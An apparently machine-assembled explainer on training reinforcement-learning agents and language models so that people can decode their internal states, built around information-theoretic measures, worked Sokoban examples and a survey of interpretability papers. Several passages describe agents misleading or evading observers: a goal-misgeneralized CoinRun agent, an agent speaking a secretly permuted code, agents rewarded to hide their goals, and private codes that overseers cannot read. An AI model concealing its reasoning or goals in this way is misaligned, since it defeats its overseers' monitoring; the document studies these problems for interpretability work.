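# Training agents so that people can decode their internal states

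## What does it mean to train an agent so that people can decode its internal state?

Training an agent to be decodable means changing how it learns, or how its designers build it, so that people can work out what it is computing from something they already understand, such as a sentence or a list of named concepts. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Most agents of interest today are neural networks, which use long lists of numbers to get from observation to action, and ordinary training doesn't label those numbers.

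Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Agents of this design outperform MuZero, a system that searches through an explicit model of its environment, and play better still when given extra time to compute. The memory that Bush and colleagues examined holds 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, 6,144 in all, and the agent revises them three times before every move. Anyone can print these numbers, but a reader can't tell from them which box the agent will push next.

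Watching an agent play may not reveal which goal it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same play throughout training, so nobody could tell from the score which one the agent had learned.

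Suppose the designers of the Sokoban agent wanted to read its plan. They could leave the network alone and change the training reward. Before each move, the agent would also emit a short message, a listener would guess the plan from it, and the agent would earn extra reward, called an auxiliary reward, when the guess was right. Or they could split the network into a part that processes the puzzle and a part that picks the move, and let only a board of labelled arrows pass from the first to the second. The board would be a bottleneck, a point in the architecture that all information from input to output must pass through, here in a form that a person can read. Bush and colleagues did neither to their agent. Their approach is described below, and the difference is important.

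### Private state, public representation, decoder

Activations are the values that a network's units take on while it processes an input, whereas weights are set during training and stay fixed afterward. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow the agent's computation unless someone adds a term for it.

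The agent's private state consists of the internal variables it computes with that an observer does not see directly, such as activations, memory and perhaps a goal. A public representation is the set of words, concept labels or symbols from which the observer tries to recover that state. The decoder is the person or model that does the recovering. Decodability is how well a particular decoder succeeds, so it depends on who or what is decoding. For example, a club player can fully decode a line of chess notation that is meaningless to someone who never learned the rules.

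For language models, the most familiar public representation is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a model as using a question to produce a series of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), then using those tokens to produce an answer. Some newer models replace the written tokens with "continuous thoughts", feeding the network's internal vector straight back in as the next input at each step. This saves computation but leaves no text to read, because the vectors have no inherent meaning in any language. Such a model is in much the same position as the Sokoban player.

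### Entropy and mutual information

To reward decodability, someone has to measure it, and the standard measure comes from information theory. Entropy expresses how uncertain an observer is about a variable. If the variable *S* takes the value *s* with probability *p(s)*, its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Suppose the Sokoban agent is heading for one of its four boxes and an observer considers each equally likely. The entropy is then 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the box.

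Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a private state *S* and a message *M*,

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the message. Let two of the boxes lie in the top half of the board and two in the bottom half, and let the agent announce "top" or "bottom" before it moves. If the announcement is always true, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is wrong one time in ten, about 1.47 bits remain and the mutual information drops to roughly 0.53, so a modest error rate has destroyed nearly half of what the message was worth. A message that reads "top" on every occasion carries 0 bits. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

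Entropy also limits how much information a message can convey about the agent's choice. If an agent goes for the same box 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, an observer has only about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about which box it will choose, so a message about that choice can't convey more than 0.24 bits.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether people can understand what the agent prints. If the agent printed *q*, *z*, *k* or *w*, one letter per box, the mutual information would be the full 2 bits, twice that of the honest "top" and "bottom". But a person who didn't know which letter stood for which box would learn nothing from it. Any proposal to maximise mutual information therefore has to include something else that makes the output readable to people.

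### The proposal

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero of Google DeepMind discuss both the reward and the bottleneck in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), though mostly in relation to people. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain how physical events give rise to experience, and the meta-problem is to explain why people believe there is such a problem. They argue that humans evolved a drive to be understood, which led them to invent words, art and other public representations. In their account, these representations all carry far less than the experience they stand for, and the hard problem persists because people keep demanding an explanation that leaves nothing out.

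In its sixth section the paper turns to how one might build a similar drive into artificial agents. Their recipe is to "add an auxiliary reward (or architectural bottleneck)" which makes the mutual information between what the agent holds privately and some public form that humans can decode as large as possible, without giving up performance on the task. They do not write this as an equation. A natural way to do so is to maximise

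J(π) + λ I(S; M),

where *J(π)* is the task reward that policy π can expect and λ sets how much a bit of decodability is worth. But a large λ would let the agent buy decodability with poor play, and "preserving task performance" sounds more like a constraint: maximise I(S; M) among policies whose task reward stays above some floor. In either form, nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for a large network, and training has to make do with estimates or bounds.

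The two remedies are not quite interchangeable, although the phrase in brackets, "or architectural bottleneck", implies that they are. A reward increases what the message reveals about the state, but the agent can still act on parts of the state that the message omits. A bottleneck is designed so that everything that affects the output passes through the public representation, but it doesn't reward the agent for revealing parts of its state that the task does not need. The reward seems better for finding out everything the Sokoban agent has worked out, and the bottleneck for the narrower question of why it made a particular move.

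The section describes a research programme; Fernando and colleagues did not train any agent on the combined objective. They cite one experiment of their own, from a few months earlier. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulates two agents that move along a circular line. An agent senses a "crossing" when it meets the other agent, a decoy that trails the other at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. One version of the reward was the mutual information between an agent's recent actions and what it later observed of the other, plus the same quantity in the reverse direction. Rewards for this kind of reciprocal influence led the agents to seek each other out, which curiosity alone did not. But actions and crossings are both outward events, so the reward does not depend on any private state, and no human has to decode anything.

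### What the cited techniques change

The proposal relies on a list of existing interpretability methods. Fernando and colleagues write that the successes and limits of this work "empirically vindicate" their claim that a drive to be understood can serve as a formal training target. However, several of the original methods do not train networks to be understood, which weakens this evidence.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are used to test whether an image classifier relies on a concept that people care about. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the trained network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of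 activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector *v*. If *h* is the network's score for "zebra", the derivative ∇h · v is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise that score, and the method reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, and discards concepts whose scores are inconsistent across runs.

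The method is applied to a network that has already been trained. One of Kim and colleagues' goals was for it to work "without any retraining or modification of the ML model". Fernando and colleagues suggest turning the measurement into an auxiliary loss, which may well be possible because it is based on gradients. But that loss would reward how strongly a concept influences the output, rather than how well an observer could recover the agent's state from a public representation. For example, a classifier could depend heavily on stripes without its internal state being any easier to decode.

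Dictionary learning departs further from the description. The work that Fernando and colleagues cite for it leaves the language model unchanged, although they present the method as a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model's features more legible. In that work, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, on 8 billion samples of the model's activations. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each set of activations as a sum of "features", with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Because it has more features than the model has neurons (4,096 in the run they study most closely), each feature can be more specific.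 At high activation levels, one feature responds almost exclusively to Arabic script, which no single neuron does.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to change the model itself, by training it to activate very few neurons at a time, but they abandoned this approach as fundamentally non-viable. To explain why, they give an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features of the text, A to D, never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty when the neuron is on but must guess among three words when it is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training for accurate prediction therefore favors the neuron that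 mixes two features.

Mutual information is also higher for the neuron that means "A or B", which carries a full bit about which feature is present, compared with about 0.81 bits for the neuron that means "A". The more informative signal here is therefore also the one that a human would find harder to name. This doesn't rule out the proposal, since sparsity is only one kind of pressure and a reward tied to labelled concepts would be another. But it does suggest that the proposal depends mostly on the requirement that the agent's states be human-decodable.

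Two other items on the list do train agents, though not in the way Fernando and colleagues describe. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) combines the ordinary team reward with a supervised loss that pulls each message towards the numerical encoding of what a large language model would say in the same situation. Fernando and colleagues write that its agents earn reward when a listener recovers the speaker's goal. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) trains a speaker and a listener on a shared task reward alone, whereas Fernando and colleagues describe attention heads regularised to produce a code that a partner can reconstruct. Its vocabulary has regularities, but a red T-shape comes out as "eee", and a human needs the table to know what that means.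 The closest fit on the list is probably the concept bottleneck model, which forces an intermediate layer to predict concepts that people have labelled.

### Changing the agent, reading the agent, predicting its output

These projects are easy to confuse because they all train something and produce words or labels alongside a neural network. Asking what the training changes and what it is meant to predict helps distinguish them.

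Bush and colleagues trained a reader, in this case a linear classifier, without changing the agent. For each square of the Sokoban board, they used such a classifier to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction. They also predicted whether the agent itself would step onto the square, and in which direction. The classifier had just 160 parameters, and its input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent's memory holds for that square. It did far better than an equivalent classifier given only the board, which is good evidence that the agent's memory contained the plan and that the classifier was not computing the plan itself. Readers of this kind can also do well on language models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two models that reason in continuous thoughts. When those thoughts were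 needed for the answer, the expected reasoning could often be decoded from them, in up to 65–93% of correctly answered cases.

However, a reader can recover only information that the agent's internal state contains. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) returned to CoinRun and found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If that is right, even the most powerful reader could not find the coin there unless the agent were changed to represent it.

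Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) make such a change in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, for example, where they train a single model on the sum of two losses. One measures how well the model answers a question after a series of continuous thoughts. The other measures how well the same model turns those thoughts into written reasoning steps when it gets them back without the question. Because the second loss also shapes the thoughts, it pushes the model to think in a form that it can later put into words. Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy than their baselines with fewer tokens, so in this case decodability does not seem to have hurt performance on the task. The design is recognisably the one that Fernando and colleagues had in mind, although it uses supervised losses rather than a reward. The written steps come from the training dataset, so a low loss establishes that someone's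 reasoning about the problem can be recovered from the thoughts, but not that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

Training can also make text predict what the agent will do without using its private state. A commentator watching a Sokoban game may correctly write "it will push the left box up" every time just from knowing the puzzle. In the notation above, such training raises the mutual information between the message and the output, without involving *S*. This is enough for some purposes, such as warning an overseer of bad moves, as long as the warnings still come when the situation changes.

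Still, a representation can be readable and related to the problem while the output depends on something else. *CALR* (2026) describes a system in which an answer model receives a question together with a series of discrete codes learned under supervision. Its accuracy was about 0.53. Replacing the codes with those from a different problem, or with one constant code, left accuracy steady. With random codes it was 0.52, and with no codes it was 0.51. The answer model was relying on the question, so studying the codes would have revealed little about what produced its answers. Bush and colleagues ran the corresponding check on their Sokoban player and found the opposite. They could steer its moves by editing the plan in its memory.

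## How is decodability turned into a quantity that training can increase?

In the objective J(π) + λ I(S; M), λ sets how much task reward one bit of information is worth. Suppose training could turn the Sokoban agent into either of two policies. Policy A earns an average reward of 0.90, and its messages carry 0.5 bits about its plan. Policy B earns 0.84, and its messages carry 1.5 bits. Their totals, 0.90 + 0.5λ and 0.84 + 1.5λ, are equal at λ = 0.06, so training should favour A below that value and B above it. This break-even value depends on the units. It would be 0.6 per bit if the designer multiplied every reward by ten, or about 0.087 per nat with the original rewards.

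The constrained form maximises I(S; M) subject to J(π) ≥ J₀, replacing the exchange rate with a floor. A floor of 0.88 selects A and a floor of 0.80 selects B. The two forms can disagree. If a third policy, C, earns 0.86 with 1.0 bits, a floor of 0.85 selects C, because B falls below the floor and A is less informative. But no value of λ selects C, since its total is below A's whenever λ is under 0.08 and below B's whenever λ is over 0.04. Someone who gradually raised λ from zero would see training jump from A to B, and might wrongly conclude that no policy lay between them.

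Objectives with this kind of weight already exist. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) trains agents to maximise E[r] + β I(A; G | X), where *r* is the reward, *G* the agent's goal for the episode, *A* its action and *X* the situation it is in. The second term, conditional mutual information, measures how much the action reveals about the goal beyond what the situation already reveals. The agent learns to signal its goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) puts a weight α on a term that keeps the agent's policy close to the one an observer would infer. As α rises, an agent that collects reward on red cells takes wider detours around cells of other colours. Neither formula determines the right weight.

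### Two bits that a reader can use and two that they can't

Suppose a Sokoban board has one box in each corner, and an agent is again equally likely to go for any of them. One agent names the corner it is heading for. Another uses the same four phrases but follows a secret table in which each phrase means the next corner clockwise, so "top left" means top right. Anyone with the right table can recover the corner from either agent's message with certainty, so I(S; M) is the full 2 bits for both.

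A person who has only the public dictionary gets both bits from the first agent's messages but looks at the wrong corner every time with the second agent's. The second agent is arguably worse than the one that printed *q*, *z*, *k* or *w*, whose messages at least looked like a code.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a result of this kind about a person who uses a machine. They show that no function of the mutual information between the person's goal and the events that follow can guarantee any level of success. In their smallest example there are two goals, and the machine delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal. The events then carry 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If someone rewires the machine so that each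 goal produces the other's outcome, the events still carry 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

The argument also applies to messages, because it requires only that relabelling doesn't change mutual information. Raising λ doesn't help either. It gives information more weight relative to task reward, but it increases the reward for the plain and secret phrases by the same amount.

### Usable information

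Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repair this by making the reader part of the definition. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. A rule *f* takes a message *m* and returns a probability for each state, written f[m](s), and when there is no message (∅) it returns a default guess. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average surprise under the best rule available:

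H_V(S | M) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[m](s)].

Usable information is the improvement over having no message:

I_V(M → S) = H_V(S | ∅) − H_V(S | M).

Xu and colleagues require *V* to include the option of ignoring the message, so usable information cannot fall below zero. If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

For the corner example, let *V* describe a reader who trusts the dictionary to some degree *w* between 0 and 1. The reader gives the named corner probability w + (1 − w)/4 and splits the rest evenly among the other three, or else ignores the phrase. With the first agent, the best choice is w = 1, and the usable information is 2 bits. With the second, the named corner is never right, so the reader does best by ignoring the phrase, and the usable information is 0. If *V* also allowed the reader to treat the named corner as *less*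 likely than the others, the reader could learn to rule it out and gain log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, from the second agent. If *V* contained every table from phrases to corners, the reader would get 2 bits from either agent.

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted enemy messages encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could convert between the encrypted text and the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans. But a human reader can learn almost nothing about the plans from the encrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with anything.

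Ordinary networks show a milder version of this. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network on recorded speech, then tested how well separate classifiers could use its activations to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. A linear classifier was right 64.6% of the time, and one with a single hidden layer was right 72.5% of the time. Both classifiers were given the same activations, so the difference is entirely in what each could use. In the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

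Choosing a decoder means deciding who should be able to understand the agent's internal states. If the decoder stands for human readers, the result applies to people with a certain vocabulary and a certain amount of time, and may not hold for others. Human judgements are also slow to collect, and training can't compute gradients through a person. A model trained to imitate human readers can replace them during training, but its mistakes then affect the agent's reward.

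A model that decodes messages itself is cheap to run and can score every message. But it isn't limited to what people can decode, so a stronger model may score a message as readable when no person could follow it. If the decoder keeps learning from phrases paired with corners, it will learn the secret table after seeing each phrase once, and both agents will then earn the same reward. Freezing the decoder to the public dictionary prevents this, but makes it harder for the agent to introduce a useful new term.

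### What the situation already gives away

The Sokoban agent could also earn credit by describing the board. The layout of the walls and boxes says a good deal about which plan the agent will form, so a message that merely repeated the layout would have high mutual information with the plan. An observer who could already see the board would learn nothing from it. The natural correction is to condition on the board *X*:

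I(S; M | X) = H(S | X) − H(S | M, X).

This works when the agent's state varies between visits to the same situation. If the network computes its state deterministically from its observations, and *X* includes them all, then H(S | X) is zero. Anyone with the network's weights and enough time could calculate the state from the board, so by Shannon's measure every message gives 0 bits of information about the state, even a perfect account of the plan. This seems wrong for a person who can see the board but not the agent's internal state.

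The conditional form of usable information in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* handles this better. It compares the same limited reader with and without the message:

I_V(M → S | X) = H_V(S | X) − H_V(S | M, X).

The plan can give the reader many bits of information even though the board determines it, because the reader can't calculate it from the board. Bush and colleagues made a similar comparison between a classifier that read the agent's memory and an equivalent one given only the board. A limited reader is therefore needed both to rule out secret codes and to give any credit for explaining a deterministic computation.

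### Replacing the unknown posterior with a trained decoder

Training needs a number it can compute from examples. Mutual information can be written as

I(S; M) = H(S) + E[log p(s | m)],

where p(s | m) is the true probability of a state given a message, also called the posterior. Nobody knows it for a neural network. The standard substitute comes from David Barber and Felix Agakov, who in 2003 replaced it with a decoder *q* that anyone can train. The error this introduces is

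E[log p(s | m)] − E[log q(s | m)] = E[KL(p(· | m) ‖ q(· | m))].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, so the right-hand side can't be negative, and it follows that

I(S; M) ≥ H(S) + E[log q(s | m)].

Any decoder gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better decoder gives a higher one. For example, suppose the agent names its corner correctly 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. The mutual information is then about 1.37 bits. A decoder that assigns 70% probability to the named corner and 10% to each of the others gives a bound of about 1.20 bits. The difference of 0.17 bits is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's.

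A designer can alternate between training the decoder, like any classifier, on pairs of states and messages and training the agent with λ(log q(s | m) − log p(s)) as an extra reward for each message. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a measure for single cases, pointwise usable information, which is negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the input. If the designer freezes the decoder so that it gives the named corner 97% and each of the others 1%, a plain label scores about +1.96 bits and a secretly permuted one about −4.64. If the decoder is free to learn, both end up at +2 bits. The formula for the bound is the same in both cases, so only freezing the decoder makes the agent use words in their public sense.

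Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the goal comes from a fixed distribution, so the H(S) term is constant and can be left out of training. But training can change the entropy of an agent's own state. If a designer still drops the term, an agent that heads for the same corner every time gets the maximum score, because the decoder always guesses right, even though the agent's messages carry 0 bits. If the activations are continuous and the decoder is scored by squared error, the agent can raise its score even more easily. Shrinking every activation to a tenth of its size cuts the error a hundredfold without making anything more readable.

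Training raises a bound rather than the quantity itself, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer some evidence of how much this matters. They studied a related lower bound, computed from how attainable a person's goals are, in 50,000 random situations with five possible goals each. On average, the events carried 0.497 bits of information about the goal, and the bound was 0.274 bits. When the situations were divided into 1,000 groups of 50, the one with the highest bound was the most informative in its group only 41.8% of the time, although on average it ranked at about the 96th percentile. These situations were favourable ones, with no permuted labels or irrelevant outcomes. The results suggest that maximising a bound is a decent way to find informative policies but will often miss the best one. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adds that loose variational bounds can make such quantities harder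 to interpret, and that channels in which an agent communicates with itself can degenerate into "verbose private codes".

### Picking the true state out of a line-up

Predicting a corner is easy, but predicting thousands of activations is hard, and most of the effort goes into details that no one cares about. The contrastive method of van den Oord and colleagues, known as InfoNCE, avoids the full prediction. Take a message, the state that produced it, and K − 1 states drawn at random from elsewhere. A critic f(s, m) gives each candidate a positive score, and training adjusts it so that the true state's share of the total is as large as possible. The loss is

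L = −E[log( f(s, m) / Σⱼ f(sⱼ, m) )],

where the sum runs over all *K* candidates, and the bound is

I(S; M) ≥ log K − L.

If the critic scores every candidate equally, its loss is log K and the bound is 0. If it always picks out the true state with certainty, its loss is 0 and the bound is log K, which is the maximum however much information the message carries. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A bound of 20 bits would require over a million candidates. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound is loose whenever the true value exceeds log K, which is likely for high-dimensional inputs such as natural images. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) calls the problem the "log-K curse".

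The bound can underestimate the information even when the true amount does not exceed the ceiling. In the four-corner example with honest labels, a line-up of four candidates often contains another state with the same corner, which even the best possible critic can't distinguish from the true one. The bound is therefore about 1.32 bits instead of 2. With 128 candidates, it is about 1.98.

The ceiling limits how much detail training encourages an agent to reveal. Once a message separates the true state from 127 others nearly every time, further detail earns almost nothing. What the agent must reveal therefore depends heavily on the other candidates. If they come from different Sokoban levels, the agent can identify the right one by describing the walls, without mentioning its plan, but if they all come from the same level, only the plan can distinguish them. Van den Oord and colleagues found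 a comparable effect in speech. The linear classifier identified 57.3% of speech sounds when the other candidates came only from other recordings, by a mixture of speakers, and 65.2% when they all came from the same recording. Perhaps the sound of a speaker's voice was often enough to pick out the right candidate when the others came from different recordings.

### Limits on estimating large amounts of information

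A better estimator cannot remove the ceiling, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose a method takes *N* samples and returns a lower bound that is correct with 99% confidence whatever the underlying distribution. For 50 samples or more, that bound will almost always be at most 2 ln *N* + 5 nats. A million samples can therefore certify no more than about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take around 10²⁹ samples.

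The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If an analyst records *N* states and never sees the same one twice, the states might come from an astronomically large set, or from one only somewhat larger than N², because *N* draws from a set of that size can easily avoid a repeat. The smaller set has an entropy of little more than 2 ln N, which caps the mutual information. A method that must be correct for every distribution has to allow for the smaller set.

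McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the mutual information between states and messages by fitting one model to the states alone and another to the states given the messages, then subtracting the second model's average surprise from the first's. Each term overestimates the entropy it stands for, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. In their experiments, the estimate still did better than the existing variational bounds.

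Usable information has the same form, a difference between two average surprises, but Xu and colleagues show that estimates of it do come with guarantees if *V* is simple enough. The estimation error has one part that depends on how flexible the reader's rules are and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If log-probabilities stay within 5 nats of zero, 100,000 samples bring the second part down to about 0.08 nats at 90% confidence. The result doesn't contradict McAllester and Stratos, because usable information measures what a particular kind of reader can do, which is also more relevant to decodability.

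A higher estimate also does not necessarily mean a better representation. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained networks to maximise the estimated mutual information between their encodings of the top and the bottom. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the encoding of the top half. In one experiment the networks were invertible by design, so the true mutual information stayed the same throughout training, but the estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose. They also trained an invertible network to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to identify. Its encodings still had the maximum mutual information, but the classifier did worse on them than on the raw pixels, where it gets about 85%. They point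 out that a lossless image format such as PNG would also preserve all the information but make it hard for a linear classifier to use.

Tschannen and colleagues also found that flexible critics gave tighter bounds, but simple ones led to encodings that the classifier could read more accurately. They conclude that the success of these methods depends heavily on the choice of network and critic and only loosely on mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) provide further support for this in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and correct it with a small modification, which improves the estimates but not performance on later tasks. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) made representations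 significantly more suitable for such tasks by building knowledge about locality in the input into the objective.

A simple critic plausibly acts as a reader with a small *V*. Its score reflects only information that is easy to extract, so training makes the information easier to extract. If so, a designer who wants human-readable messages should care more about whether the critic's limitations resemble a person's than about how tight the bound is. But the readers in these experiments were linear classifiers, and none of the experiments tested whether people could understand the encodings.

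### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks similar on paper and has nearly the opposite aim. It seeks an internal representation *Z* of the input *X* that predicts a target *Y* while keeping as little as possible of everything else:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z).

The information bottleneck objective penalises information about the input. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to agents. An encoder turns the state of the environment into a noisy code, the policy receives only that code, and training maximises reward subject to a limit on the mutual information between the state and the code. The Sokoban agent might then have to discard the position of a box that no longer matters.

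A penalty also needs a different kind of estimate. Training can safely increase information by pushing up a lower bound, such as the one the decoder *q* provides, but to reduce information safely it should push down an upper bound. The usual upper bound is E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))], where *r* is a simple distribution that stands in for the true overall distribution of codes. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing the true distribution requires a sum over every state of the environment, which is intractable in most non-trivial cases.

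An information bottleneck limits how much information a message carries, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can read the message. The secret table passes exactly as much information as the plain one. Compression may still help a decoder by leaving less to decode. A designer could combine the two terms, rewarding messages for information about the plan and penalising them for copying the board, but the reward for readability would still have to depend on how well the reader decodes them.

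### Activations, goals and outputs

None of these formulas specifies what *S* is. If the agent with a box in each corner moves up when its target is in the top half and down when the target is in the bottom half, the message "top" carries the full 1 bit of information about its next move but only 1 of the 2 bits about its target. The 6,144 numbers in the agent's memory may also reflect the walls, the other boxes and the later stages of the plan, and "top" conveys very little of that. An agent rewarded for revealing its next move would only need to say "top". One rewarded for revealing its target would have to name the corner, and one rewarded for revealing its activations would benefit from describing as much of its memory as the message allowed.

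Activations are the most literal reading of "private state", and the limits on estimation are most severe for them. Mutual information also treats all bits alike, so describing a trivial detail counts as much as an equally long description of the plan. A designer could instead choose a named part of the state, such as the direction in which the agent intends to push a box off each square. That variable has only five values per square, so a decoder can predict it fairly easily. But someone first has to find the variable in the network, as Bush and colleagues did.

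Goals are easier to handle when the experimenter assigns them. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, the term I(A; G | X) equals the average KL divergence between the agent's policy for its actual goal and a policy that doesn't depend on the goal. The experimenter samples a goal, lets the agent play and measures the divergence at each step. If the agent has picked up a goal by itself, the experimenter has no label for it. If the public representation is the agent's behaviour, two goals that lead to the same behaviour are also indistinguishable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a hundred goals that produce only two kinds of behaviour, so the behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. A reward for revealing goals through play could not have separated "get the coin" from "go right" during CoinRun training, because both goals led to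 the same behaviour.

Outputs need no special labelling, because the agent produces them anyway. The objective becomes I(Y; M | X), where *Y* is the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) estimates a reward of this kind for language models with a conditional version of the contrastive bound. If an agent computes its message and its output separately from the same state, the message carries at least as many bits about the state as about the output. But an agent can earn the full reward for information about the output with a message that gives only its next move, even if the observer still can't tell which box the agent is after.

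## What happens when agents are rewarded for informative messages?

Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers tried rewards of this kind on small networks playing simple games. Most researchers got more informative messages, but whether people could understand the messages depended on who decoded them during training.

### Rewarding influence on other agents

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. They used two games in which five agents collect apples on a shared map, and each agent sees only the area around it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking can strip the map of apples. An agent's reward at each step is αe + βc, where *e*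 is the reward from the game and *c* is the agent's influence.

To calculate the influence of a purple agent on a yellow one, the program records the probabilities that yellow's policy gives to its possible moves after seeing what purple did. It then reruns the policy with moves that purple could have made instead, keeping everything else the same. Averaging over these counterfactual moves, weighted by how likely purple was to make each one, gives yellow's probabilities if it took no account of purple. Purple's reward is the KL divergence between yellow's actual probabilities and this average. With several other agents *j*, the influence of agent *k* is

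c = Σⱼ KL(p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)),

where *a* is an action and *s* is what the agent sees.

Suppose purple moves on 20% of steps and otherwise stands still. Yellow heads north with 90% probability if purple moves and 15% if it doesn't, so it heads north 30% of the time overall. Purple then gets a reward of 1.15 bits for moving and 0.09 for standing still. The average reward is 0.30 bits, which is also the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. Rewarding each action separately lets purple learn which of its actions had an effect.

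One agent in Cleanup learned something close to this example. It crossed the map only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered. A yellow agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the yellow agent's field of view. Jaques and colleagues worked out this code by watching recordings, so a person could evidently decode it, at least with some effort.

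In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a separate channel for sending one symbol per step. In Cleanup, training the choice of symbol on influence alone, with no reward from the game, worked best. They argue that this kind of influence should be harmless because the listener learns its moves only from the game reward, so it can ignore useless symbols and will change its plans only if that increases its reward. In support, they found that agents influenced by messages more often also got more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They caution that the agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable symbols would have lost its influence, and that this may not hold in one-off encounters.

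Both versions require access to the other agents' networks. In a third version, each agent instead learns a model of the others by watching them. Without any influence reward, the agents collected a total of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. The totals rose to 190 and 1,073 with influence through actions, 166 and 951 with influence through symbols, and 392 and 588 with the learned model. These gains are large, but the figures come from the best settings in a random search. Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer competitor inflates the total.

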